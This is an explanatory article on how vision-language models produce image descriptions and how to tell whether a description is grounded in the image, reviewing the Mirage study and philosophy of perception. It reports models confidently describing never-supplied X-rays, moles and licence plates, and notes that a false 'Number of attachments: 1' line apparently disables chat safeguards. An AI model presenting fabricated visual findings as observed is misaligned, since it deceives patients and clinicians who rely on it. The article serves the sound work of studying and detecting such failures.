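# Detecting hallucinated image descriptions: checks on the output and evidence of visual grounding

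## How a model turns an image into a description

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, transcribe documents, answer questions about charts and draft radiology reports. Some of the text describes things the image does not show, which researchers call hallucinated content. The term also covers any visual claim a model makes without being given an image.

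A VLM can describe an image it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's GPT-5 the request "Please interpret this chest X-ray. Are there any abnormal findings?" with no image attached. The model returned a report in the standard radiological format, listing normal heart contours, clear lungs, no pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and no visible pneumothorax (air outside the lung), and concluding "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected on this radiograph." They call such a reply a mirage. They left the image out on purpose, but a model would receive the same input if a clinic's software failed to upload an X-ray. A VLM could give a similar report when it does receive an X-ray of a healthy chest.

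Nothing in GPT-5's report would look odd next to an X-ray of a healthy chest. Can a description made without the image make all the same claims as one made with it? If so, can anything else in the text distinguish them? If not, what test would show whether the image influenced the words? The answers depend on how a model gets from pixels to words.

### From pixels to words

Most current VLMs join a vision encoder to a language model through a small connecting network. Liu, Li and colleagues introduced one such model, LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), and *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits it with making this layout standard. The InternVL and Qwen-VL families later adopted the same layout.

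The model first cuts the image into small squares called patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on VLMs, gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then yields 196 patches. The encoder flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a vector, a row of numbers of fixed length.

A transformer, the type of neural network also used in current language models, then processes these vectors together. In every layer, each patch's vector takes in information from the other patches, so the vector for a patch at the edge of the lung also reflects the ribs and heart around it. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing without Looking* that deleting a patch's vector after this stage may not remove what the patch showed, because other vectors may already contain some of that information.

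The encoder discards some visual detail. Developers usually pretrain encoders to match images with text, and *From Pixels to Words* argues that this training emphasises general meaning and discards texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. The language model receives only the encoder's output and cannot go back to the pixels to recover the missing detail.

Next comes the connecting network, often called the projector. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector called an embedding. The projector converts the encoder's vectors into vectors of that same length. In LLaVA it is a single learned matrix W, so that

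H = W · Z

where Z holds the encoder's features and H the resulting image tokens. Qwen3-VL, which the Qwen Team describes in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), has a two-layer network in this place, and it also merges each block of two by two neighbouring features into one image token. What happens to the image tokens afterwards is surprisingly plain. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors simply go into the language model's context, the same way as the embedding of any other token.

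This basic design varies between models. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of its encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps the image out of the token sequence and connects it through separate attention layers. Some designs have no separate encoder. For example, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) adapts the patch projection of Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified, with one visual token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. In all of these designs, a language model still writes the text one token at a time.

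For that last step Liu and colleagues give a formula. With V for the image, Q for the prompt and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

p(x₁, …, xₙ | V, Q) = ∏ p(xᵢ | V, Q, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Each choice depends on the image tokens, the prompt and the text written so far.

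Each factor in the product is a token probability. For example, after the words "No pleural", a model might give "effusion" a probability of 0.93 and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. For yes-or-no questions, researchers often compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. Lan and colleagues use the margin log p(yes) − log p(no), which is zero when the two answers are equally probable and about 1.4 (with natural logarithms) when "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.2.

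To compute these probabilities, the language model passes every token through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector that represents one token after one layer, so in a model with 32 layers the word "effusion" has 32 hidden states, one per layer. Attention moves information between tokens, and its weights measure how strongly one token draws on each of the others. For example, in one layer, 70% of the attention from "effusion" might go to "No pleural" and 5% to the image tokens. This would not be surprising, because anyone who has read a few radiology reports can complete the phrase without seeing the image.

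### Why the text stays fluent without the image

Without V, every factor in the formula is still a proper probability distribution. The model can always compute a next token from the prompt and the words so far, so a missing image doesn't stall the procedure or raise an error. An application can check for a missing attachment before it calls the model, but that check is separate from text generation.

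The image can also be lost in ways that are harder to notice than a failed upload. The file may arrive but be completely black. Or the medical image may be intact and its tokens correctly placed, but the model's output probabilities are the same whichever image those tokens encode. In all these cases, the language model still supplies the grammar, medical vocabulary and report format, so the text reads as well as it would if the model had used the image.

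The language model is also by far the largest part of the system. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which a projector of 50 million parameters connects a vision encoder of 400 million to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion. (Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts.) Only the projector is trained. GLM-5.2 is unchanged from when it handled only text, so its ability to write a chest report cannot depend on seeing an image. Most developers also train the language model on images. Qwen3-VL's training starts with the projector alone and then updates every part, using a mixture that still includes text-only data to preserve the model's language ability.

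A model acquires a language prior from its training text, meaning the probabilities it would assign to possible answers from the wording and its training alone, without the image. If asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, it gives "yellow" a high probability even if the banana is green. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) uses the term for the model's reliance on such textual patterns, and attributes over-reliance to the far greater quantity and diversity of data in text pretraining.

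One might expect training on images to cure this, since a model that ignores the picture will get answers wrong. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how large the penalty is. Standard training minimises a loss, the average of −log p(correct answer). They compare the best model that uses the image with the best model that ignores it, and show that the losses differ by

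I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the average uncertainty once the image is known too. The difference, called the conditional mutual information, is how much information the image provides about the answer beyond what the question provides.

Using the image can reduce a model's training loss only slightly. In an invented example, the answer to a question is "no" for 95 films in 100, and the film always shows the correct answer. A model that never uses the film and always gives "no" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss only about 0.29 bits higher than a model that reads every film perfectly. If the answers were split evenly, the gap would be a full bit. Training on questions with predictable answers therefore does little to favor a model that uses the film.

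Ahmed and colleagues prove only that ignoring the image can increase the loss very little, not that trained models ignore it. The model with the lowest loss still uses the image whenever it carries any information about the answer. To explain why a trained model might ignore the image anyway, they hypothesize that the language model starts training close to the best predictions that text allows, which leaves little error for the visual side to learn from. This seems plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

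They treat the missing image separately. If every training question about a picture comes with its picture, the loss places no constraint at all on what the model does when the picture is absent. Suppose, they continue, that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

The term p̂(v | q) is the probability of image v given question q. If one kind of image is much more probable than the others, the result is close to the answer for that kind. A request to interpret a chest X-ray then gets roughly the answer that would suit the most probable chest X-ray.

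The averaging is an assumption, and the equation does not show whether anything like a picture forms inside the model. The premise about training data is also too simple, since some datasets include questions that the picture cannot answer. Text-only data help little, because an ordinary document contains no example of someone declining to describe a film that never arrived. Still, the argument is a reason not to expect a model to stop and report a missing image unless its developers trained it to.

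### Four kinds of evidence

Someone deciding whether to trust a description can look in up to four places, depending on what they have access to.

| Evidence | What the checker examines | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | The prompt and the text, with token probabilities where available | The text; for probabilities, an interface that returns them |
| The output compared with the image | Whether each claim matches the picture | The text, the image, and a person or second model able to judge; no access to the VLM |
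| Behaviour under a changed image | Whether the answer changes when the checker removes, blanks, replaces or edits the image | The ability to run the same model again on chosen inputs |
| Internal states | Hidden states and attention during generation | The model's weights, or a provider that exposes these values |

A comparison with the image tests whether the description is true, which is a different property from whether the image caused it.

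Researchers usually sort detection methods by how much access to the model they need instead, and their labels do not match these rows exactly. Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, call a method black-box if it uses only the model's responses, gray-box if it uses token probabilities and white-box if it uses hidden states. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, classify token probabilities as black-box. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) lists "logits-based" detection as white-box, although logits are just the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check which definitions each paper uses.

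The labels also don't capture all the differences in what methods do. RadFlag, one of the black-box methods that Lawal and colleagues include, has the model answer the same question about the same image several times and measures how well the answers agree. It doesn't use the model's internals, but a finished report isn't enough, because someone must be able to run the model again with the original image. VASE, another method in their collection, is labeled gray-box but also generates answers from slightly altered copies of the image, which places it partly in the third row of the table.

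Work on internal states relies heavily on probes, which are small classifiers that take a hidden state as input and predict some property of the response. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. Given the hidden state for "effusion", a probe might return 0.9 for "this answer did not rely on the image". The probe learns its weights from labelled examples, so its output can be no more meaningful than those labels.

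Most studies of detectors report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that the detector gives a random hallucinated item a higher score than a random correct one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not determine the score at which to raise an alarm or the share of alarms that would be false.

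The person holding the description often has the least access to the model and its input. White-box methods typically need a model that runs on one's own machines, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), whereas commercial interfaces commonly return token probabilities. A clinic that pays for a commercial model can rerun a request without the film, or with a different film, but cannot see the hidden states. A doctor who opens the finished report a week later may have only its text. Ahmed and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which a radiology report or an invoice field is checked, if at all, by a person or program that did not see the model's input.

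## A correct description and a grounded description are different things

A model that never received a chest X-ray can still describe it correctly. If it reports clear lungs and the patient's lungs happen to be clear, someone who compares the report with the film will find no errors. But if the film had shown a collapsed lung, the model would have written the same report.

A description has causal grounding when its words depend on what the image shows, so that a relevant change in the image would change the words. Truth is a separate property, so a grounded description can be true or false, and so can an ungrounded one.

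| | Grounded in the image | Not grounded in the image |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate reading: the film shows a broken rib and the model reports it. With an intact rib, it would have reported no fracture. | Lucky confabulation: the upload fails, the model reports clear lungs, and the lungs on the film are clear. |
| False | Misreading: a fold of skin leaves a line on the film and the model reports a pneumothorax. Without the line, it would have reported none. | False confabulation: the upload fails, the model reports clear lungs, and the film shows a pneumothorax. |

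The two kinds of false report need different remedies. A sharper film or a better vision encoder might prevent the misreading, but neither would help with the failed upload.

A model that receives the film but would have produced the same report for any other film also belongs in the right-hand column. When the file is missing, "true" means true of the image the user intended to send. If no such image exists, the description is still ungrounded, but it is neither true nor false because there is no image to compare it with.

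### What researchers mean by hallucination

Researchers apply the word "hallucination" to different parts of this table. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) warns of plausible descriptions that do not correspond to the visual content. This is the usual definition, and it covers the whole bottom row, including misreadings. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) instead describes work on object hallucination as concerning answers that come from dataset priors or language bias "rather than the image". That description fits the right-hand column, where some of the answers are true.

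Asadi and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from mirages by what they call the epistemic frame. In a hallucination, the model adds ungrounded details within a valid frame, such as an extra object in a photograph it did receive. A mirage can be correct in every detail, but its frame is false because the model describes an input that the user never provided and the rest of the conversation builds on it.

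Their definition of a mirage fits the failed upload, including when no intended image exists. It applies less clearly to a model that receives a film and ignores it. The frame is then valid because there is a film, but nothing in the report comes from it. The definition also requires the reply to express no uncertainty, so a hedged description of a missing film would not be a mirage, although it would be just as ungrounded.

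### Grice and Lewis on seeing

Philosophers call the human counterpart of the top right-hand cell a veridical hallucination. The person's experience matches the scene in front of them, but they are not seeing it.

In *The Causal Theory of Perception*, Grice (1961) imagined someone to whom it looks as if there is a clock on the shelf. There is a clock there, in full view, but an expert is producing the impression by stimulating the person's cortex, and the impression stays the same when the clock is moved or taken away. Grice was inclined to say that this person does not see the clock, because the clock plays no part in producing the impression.

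Grice also recognised that something can affect how things look without being seen. A concealed torch that lights up an object on a dark night affects how the object looks, yet nobody sees the torch. He therefore required a seen object to contribute in the same kind of way as a hand in good light makes it look as if a hand is there, and he left it to specialists to describe how that happens. This gives little guidance about a VLM, which has no retina or optic nerve to compare with ours.

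Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, dropped the requirement that seeing involve a standard mechanism. A prosthetic eye made of a camera, a computer and electrodes would work quite differently from a natural eye, but he held that a blind person with a good one would see. On his account, seeing depends on what the person would have experienced if the scene had been different. He required a large class of possible scenes, divided into many separate groups. Any scene in the class would have to cause a closely matching experience, and scenes from different groups would have to cause different experiences.

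The condition carries over to images and text. If d(v) is the description a model would give of image v, then

1. d(v) closely fits v, for every image v in the large class;
2. d(v) differs from d(w), whenever v and w belong to different groups.

The second clause excludes descriptions too general to distinguish one image from another, such as "This is a medical image", which is true of every chest film. Lewis wrote about visual experience, but the same pattern can hold between images and a model's words, whether or not the model has any experience. His condition requires both dependence and accuracy. The table treats them separately, so a misreading can count as grounded if it varies systematically with the image.

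One of Lewis's examples shows how an image can cause a true description without grounding it. A blind man wears a light meter connected to electrodes in his brain. Whenever the scene is bright enough, the electrodes give him an experience of one particular landscape, and by chance he is facing a landscape that matches it. The scene causes an accurate experience, but any other scene that bright would have caused the same one. A VLM could behave similarly, replying that no image is attached when the file is missing and reporting a normal chest for every film it receives. The film would trigger the report, but what it showed would make no difference.

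In another example, a man hallucinates at random while a computer predicts each hallucination from his earlier brain states and lights a screen in front of him to match. His experience matches the scene every time, but only because the same brain states cause both. A referral note can create the same pattern. If it mentions a known effusion on the left, the patient's illness has caused both the note and the shadow on the film. A model that used only the notes could therefore be correct on a thousand films, and this would not prove that it had used any of the films.

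The most serious objection concerns a case that Lewis himself called hard. A man's eye works normally and gives him an accurate experience of the scene. If the scene were any different, a censor would cause exactly the same experience, but as things are the censor does nothing. Lewis classed this as veridical hallucination, since no change in the scene would have changed the experience.

Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, called the censor example a clear case of seeing, because the scene produces the experience through a healthy visual system and the censor never acts. He proposed that stepwise dependence should also count, where each step depends on the one before even though the experience does not depend on the scene. If the scene had been different, the signal in the optic nerve would have been different. If the signal had been different but the scene had not, the censor would have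 stayed idle and the experience would have changed.

Lewis replied in a postscript, which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprint in their anthology *Vision and Mind*. He agreed that stepwise dependence explains why people are inclined to call this seeing, but he still held that it is not seeing, because the man cannot tell one scene from another by sight. Lewis considered that ability the essential feature of seeing.

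Lewis's answer seems better for judging a VLM, because a doctor needs to know that a film of a collapsed lung would have produced a different report. Le Catt's correction also assumes that the censor is separate from the visual mechanism, and he conceded that there would be no clear verdict if the censor were built in. A VLM's language prior is built in, since the same layers usually process the image tokens and the words.

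Some philosophers doubt that the ordinary concept of seeing includes a causal condition. Paul Snowdon, in another chapter of Noe and Thompson's anthology, accepts that most educated people believe that a seen object affects the viewer, but points out that this could be common knowledge rather than part of what "see" means. We can ask whether a different film would have led to a different radiology report without settling this dispute.

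### The argument from content and truth

The case against inferring grounding from a finished description has two premises:

1. The content of a description does not determine what caused it.
2. A true description can arise without information from the image.

It follows that neither the content of a description nor its truth proves that the description is grounded.

The first premise holds because any text that a VLM can produce from a film also has some probability of appearing without it, unless the software discards unlikely tokens. That probability can be tiny, though, so a correct description may still be strong evidence. How strong depends on the ratio

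P(correct | grounded) / P(correct | ungrounded)

Suppose an X-ray film has an eight-digit serial number in the corner. If a model that uses the film transcribes the number correctly nine times in ten, and a guess is right once in 100 million, a correct transcription favours grounding by 90 million to one. Now suppose 95 films in 100 show no pneumothorax. A model that always reports "no pneumothorax" is right 95% of the time, so a correct report favours grounding by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05 to one, even if a model that uses the film is always right.

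The serial number still doesn't prove that the description is grounded in the image, because the number may also appear in the prompt or the file name, or the film may come from a textbook in the training data. A checker has to rule out these other sources before relying on the number.

The second premise needs only one case, and the failed upload with healthy lungs is one. The model learned what to say about healthy lungs from real films, so images did contribute to its report, but they were films of other patients. Lewis considered a similar case, in which visual memory makes a person hallucinate a scene from long ago. The past scene causes an experience that matches it, but the person does not see that scene because it is not before his eyes.

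A description's content or truth alone can't prove that it is grounded in the image. This doesn't mean that any particular correct description is ungrounded, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

If a model is asked what evidence it used, its reply is more text, and the first premise applies to that text too. Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, tested such replies with photographs divided into transparent layers, one for the background and one for each object. They gave models each full picture with its layers, asked 300 questions across 93 scenes, and had the models list the layers that supported each answer. As questions required more layers, the lists lost accuracy much faster than the answers did.

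A model can therefore give the right answer and cite the wrong evidence. This is a reason to distrust the citation, but it doesn't show what caused the answer. Sai Teja and colleagues caution that the cited layers may not reflect the model's internal reasoning, so a model could cite the wrong layers even when its answer depended on the right objects.

### The yellow banana

A model receives a photograph of a yellow banana and answers "yellow" when asked for the colour. Its language prior leads to the same answer without the photograph. The matching answers do not show that the model ignored the photograph.

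The answer may be overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. If the photograph and the language prior would each have led to "yellow" on its own, removing the photograph does not change the answer.

Two invented models show the difference. Each adds a contribution from the text to one from the image, then answers "yellow" if the total is positive and "blue" if it is negative. The text contributes +2 in both models. The image contributes 4 points towards the colour it shows in model A, but only 1 point in model B. The percentages are the probabilities of each model's answer, assuming that the totals are log-odds and that yellow and blue are the only options.

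| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 2 + 4 = 6: "yellow" (99.8%) | 2 + 1 = 3: "yellow" (95%) |
| No image | 2: "yellow" (88%) | 2: "yellow" (88%) |
| Blue banana | 2 − 4 = −2: "blue" (88%) | 2 − 1 = 1: "yellow" (73%) |

If both models choose the more probable word, they give the same answers in the first two rows but different answers for the blue banana. Model A's "yellow" was grounded, since a blue banana would have changed it. The photograph had some influence on Model B, raising the probability of "yellow" from 88% to 95%, but its answer was not grounded because it would have said "yellow" even if the banana were blue. Real models do not necessarily combine text and image by simple addition.

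Lewis's account can accommodate model A. He allowed that a person can see the scene in front of them even if their eyesight would fail in some other scenes, such as one with a powerful laser beam that would blind them at once. Likewise, model A's failure to report the colour of an absent banana does not count against its answer about a banana in the photograph.

This limits a test that Asadi and colleagues suggest, which compares a model's answers to a type of question with and without images. They write that systems whose outputs do not meaningfully shift are, by definition, not grounding their reasoning in the image. But on a set of photographs containing only yellow bananas, model A's chosen answers would not shift at all. The test can also make the opposite error. If a model reports a missing file when it receives no film, but gives every film the same normal report, its output shifts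 completely when the film is removed, although the content of the film never mattered. A counterfactual edit, such as turning the banana blue, tests more directly whether the answer depends on the image's content.

### Claims, answers and models

A description usually makes several claims, and they can come from different sources. If a model writes "A banana lies next to a chipped mug. The banana is yellow," it may have taken the banana and the chip from the photograph but added "yellow" because the word "banana" was already in the text.

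In that case "yellow" depends on which fruit the photograph shows, but not on the fruit's colour. If the photograph had shown a plum, the second sentence might have been "The plum is purple." But the model would still have called a blue banana yellow. The colour claim is grounded only if the word changes with the banana's colour while the fruit stays the same.

Whether a claim is grounded may also depend on its position in the description. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* cites earlier research in which models depend less on the image as they generate more tokens, so the first claims in a long description could be grounded and the last ones not. The paper also uses "grounding" in another sense, to mean linking words to locations in an image, for instance by drawing a box around the mug. A correctly placed box does not by itself show that the model wrote "chipped"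 because of what is in the box.

A one-word answer makes only one claim, so the answer is grounded if that claim is. Calling a report with ten findings "grounded" is ambiguous, because seven findings might depend on the X-ray and three might not. A doctor deciding whether to treat a pneumothorax needs to know whether that particular finding is grounded, and the other nine may not help determine this.

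A model's general tendency to use images is also a separate matter. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on 493 images of objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana, and compared each model's final scores for the colour in the image and the object's usual colour. The colour in the image scored higher in 96% of cases for LLaVA-OneVision, but in only 58% for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.

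The disposition also depends on what the question is about. For BLIP-2, the answer that matched the image scored higher in 92% of cases about colour but 58% of cases about the relative size of objects. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat the size results with caution because agreement fell to between 48% and 54% when they asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger. The word "bigger" may therefore explain some of the apparent use of the image.

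When the models answered with the object's usual colour, simple probes could still recover the colour in the image from their hidden states, almost as accurately as when the models answered correctly. Information about the image inside a model is therefore not enough to ground its answer. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make the same distinction for a language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. A probe might recover the position of the pieces from the model's activations even if the model did not use that information to choose its moves.

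A model that usually ignores images may still give a grounded answer about one of them. Lewis described a similar case, in which a prosthetic eye has a loose wire and usually produces meaningless splotches. Whenever the wire touches its contact, the eye works perfectly and the person sees, even if this happens rarely.

A high rate also doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is grounded. Lewis's condition for seeing has a similar problem. He described a wizard whose spell makes an onlooker hallucinate at random, and the hallucination happens to match the wizard. Lewis meant this as a clear case of not seeing, but in the postscript in Noe and Thompson he admitted that his condition counted it as seeing, because the onlooker's eyes would work normally on a wide range of scenes without the wizard.

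A VLM may report the colours of cars and shirts correctly but call every banana yellow. Its answers about cars and shirts depend on the image, but this doesn't show that its answer about a banana does. Whether that "yellow" is grounded depends on what the model would have answered if the same photograph had shown a banana of another colour.

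## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

If a model receives no image, every visual detail in its answer must come from the prompt or from training. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues withheld images to study ungrounded descriptions directly. They counted how often models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described a missing image, and then how many benchmark questions the models could answer without the images.

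### Phantom-0

Their first test, Phantom-0, consists of 200 open-ended questions about images that don't exist, with ten questions in each of 20 categories. The categories include chest X-rays, bird photographs, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. One question is, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question without further instructions, but if it could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

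GPT-5 then judged each response. The researchers asked it whether the response mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty, and they counted every response that did neither as a mirage:

mirage rate = 100% − share of responses that GPT-5 flagged

For example, if 30 of a model's 200 responses pointed out that no image had arrived and another 20 hedged, its mirage rate would be 75%.

Every model, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged more than 60% across the categories. Newer versions sometimes had higher rates than older ones. Gemini-3-Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd.

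The scoring rule is fairly loose. GPT-5 did not have to confirm that a response described anything visual, so a reply that only told the user to see a doctor could count as a mirage. GPT-5 also judged its own responses, and the paper reports no comparison of its verdicts with human ones. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the fact that the behaviour occurs, which is clear from the paper's examples.

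The rates also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," most models reached 90 to 100%. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect.

The models noticed a missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces for developers, but the difference disappeared when the prompt included that second phrase. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the chat interfaces have safeguards which the phrase disables. But the phrase is also a false statement that an image is present, and the models might simply be answering as if it were true. Software that builds prompts automatically can introduce the same error, for example when a clinic's program writes "1 attachment" before checking whether the upload worked.

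### Gemini's diagnoses

To see what medical mirages contain, the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a pathology image and a photograph of a mole. They ran each request 200 times with the same wording, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes when it picks tokens.

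The most common results included "normal" and a category that combined refusals, empty replies and acknowledgements that no image was there. Diseases together were more common than either, and they included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Asadi and colleagues conclude that mirages are biased towards pathology.

The experiment had no comparison group of real images sent with similar questions, so it can't show whether Gemini exaggerated disease or reproduced how often it appears in such images. The prompt said that one image was attached, called it "my" scan and asked for a final diagnosis. People tend to photograph the moles that worry them, and published medical images often illustrate a disease. If a model describes the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question, as Ahmed and colleagues suppose, it might well describe a lot of disease.

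This limits how far the result generalises to other prompts, but the result is just as worrying for a patient whose upload fails and who then reads that a mole is a melanoma. GPT-5's chest report, which described clear lungs and a normal heart, was also a mirage.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Phantom-0's questions have no correct answers because there are no images. In the next experiment, four models answered questions from six benchmarks that do have correct answers, with and without the images. VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA covers microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine more broadly. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME test general and academic knowledge, the last two with video.

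They defined the mirage score of a model on a benchmark as

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (43.8%) without images and 61.5% with them, a gain of 17.7 percentage points. Its mirage score, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, was therefore about 71%.

Asadi and colleagues report that the models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and those for medical benchmarks were near the top of that range.

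A mirage score of 71% does not mean that GPT-5.1 ignored the image in 71% of its correct answers. A model that can answer correctly without an image, as with the yellow banana, may still use the image when it has one.

The score also counts lucky guesses. VQA-RAD's 430 test questions all have yes-or-no answers. A model that got 80% right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, even if the questions contained no clues. MicroVQA has up to five options per question. If we assume guessing gets 20% right and subtract that from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies, its score falls from 71% to 57%, which is still a lot to get from text.

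One of the paper's strongest claims conflicts with its own results. Asadi and colleagues report that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model on every benchmark, but their counts of correct answers, published for three models on three of the benchmarks, include two exceptions. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 questions (32.2%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

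These counts give an average mirage score of about 63% across all nine pairs, and about 50% for Gemini-3-Pro. The counts may come from a separate run, and they leave out three benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.5. But the paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures, so "70 to 80%" should be treated with caution.

The multiple-choice prompts for these tests required the model to select exactly one option, so it had no permitted way to report a missing image. Several also named the benchmark. The researchers found that naming MicroVQA or MedXpertQA-MM raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. They suggest that models have learned the structure of these public datasets and may have seen leaked test questions during training.

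### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The researchers tested how much a benchmark's text reveals about the answers by training a model to exploit it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images.

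On ReXVQA's held-out test questions, this "super-guesser" did better than every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test.

The result shows that ReXVQA's questions contain enough clues to identify many of the answers. Asadi and colleagues mention patterns left by language models used to help write benchmark questions. As a hypothetical example, if the correct option were usually the most detailed one, a model could learn this from 100,000 examples without learning what a lung looks like.

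The comparison with radiologists is less informative than it sounds, because the super-guesser had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, while a radiologist had no reason to study how the options were worded. The super-guesser's result shows that Gemini and GPT-5 could have scored well on ReXVQA by using the same clues, though not that they did. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can read X-rays.

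### Telling the model to guess

People who build benchmarks often look for questions that text alone can answer. A common method is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Researchers tried this with GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, telling it that the image "has been removed for this question" and asking for its best guess and the reason for it.

GPT-5.1 was more accurate on all three benchmarks in the mirage condition, in which the prompt did not mention that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in that condition in 23 categories, worse in five and equally well in two.

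GPT-5.1 had the same questions and the same training in both conditions, so the text must contain some usable clues that the model failed to use when guessing. A benchmark filter based on explicit guessing will therefore miss some of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues further suggest that the model has two modes. It reasons cautiously from the question when it is told that the image is missing, and draws on otherwise unused associations when it responds as though an image exists. They acknowledge that this explanation is an inference. The added instruction also invited a guess and asked for a written reason, and either change might have led GPT-5.1 to reason less carefully. A third prompt that announced the missing image but otherwise asked for the usual answer would help separate these explanations. The comparison also covers only one model.

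### B-Clean

The researchers' remedy is B-Clean, a method for filtering an existing benchmark. Each candidate model first answers every question without images. If C₁ is the set of questions that model 1 gets right, C₂ the set for model 2 and so on, the cleaned version of a benchmark B is

B-Clean = B \ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)

One correct answer from any candidate is therefore enough to remove a question. The models then receive the images and answer the remaining questions. The results below do not include an optional step that trains a text-only model to find more questions to discard.

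| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 240 of 1,042 | 514 of 2,000 | 428 of 1,730 |
| GPT-5.1, accuracy before → after | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, partly because models can guess correctly by luck. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean would discard all of those even if the text contained no clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues caution that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean a bad benchmark.

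The falling accuracies are also hard to interpret, because the filter selects questions on which every model's guess was wrong. The wording of some of these questions will point to the wrong option. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% right with the images, below the 20% expected from choosing among five options at random. This score doesn't measure the share of microscope images that GPT-5.1 can understand.

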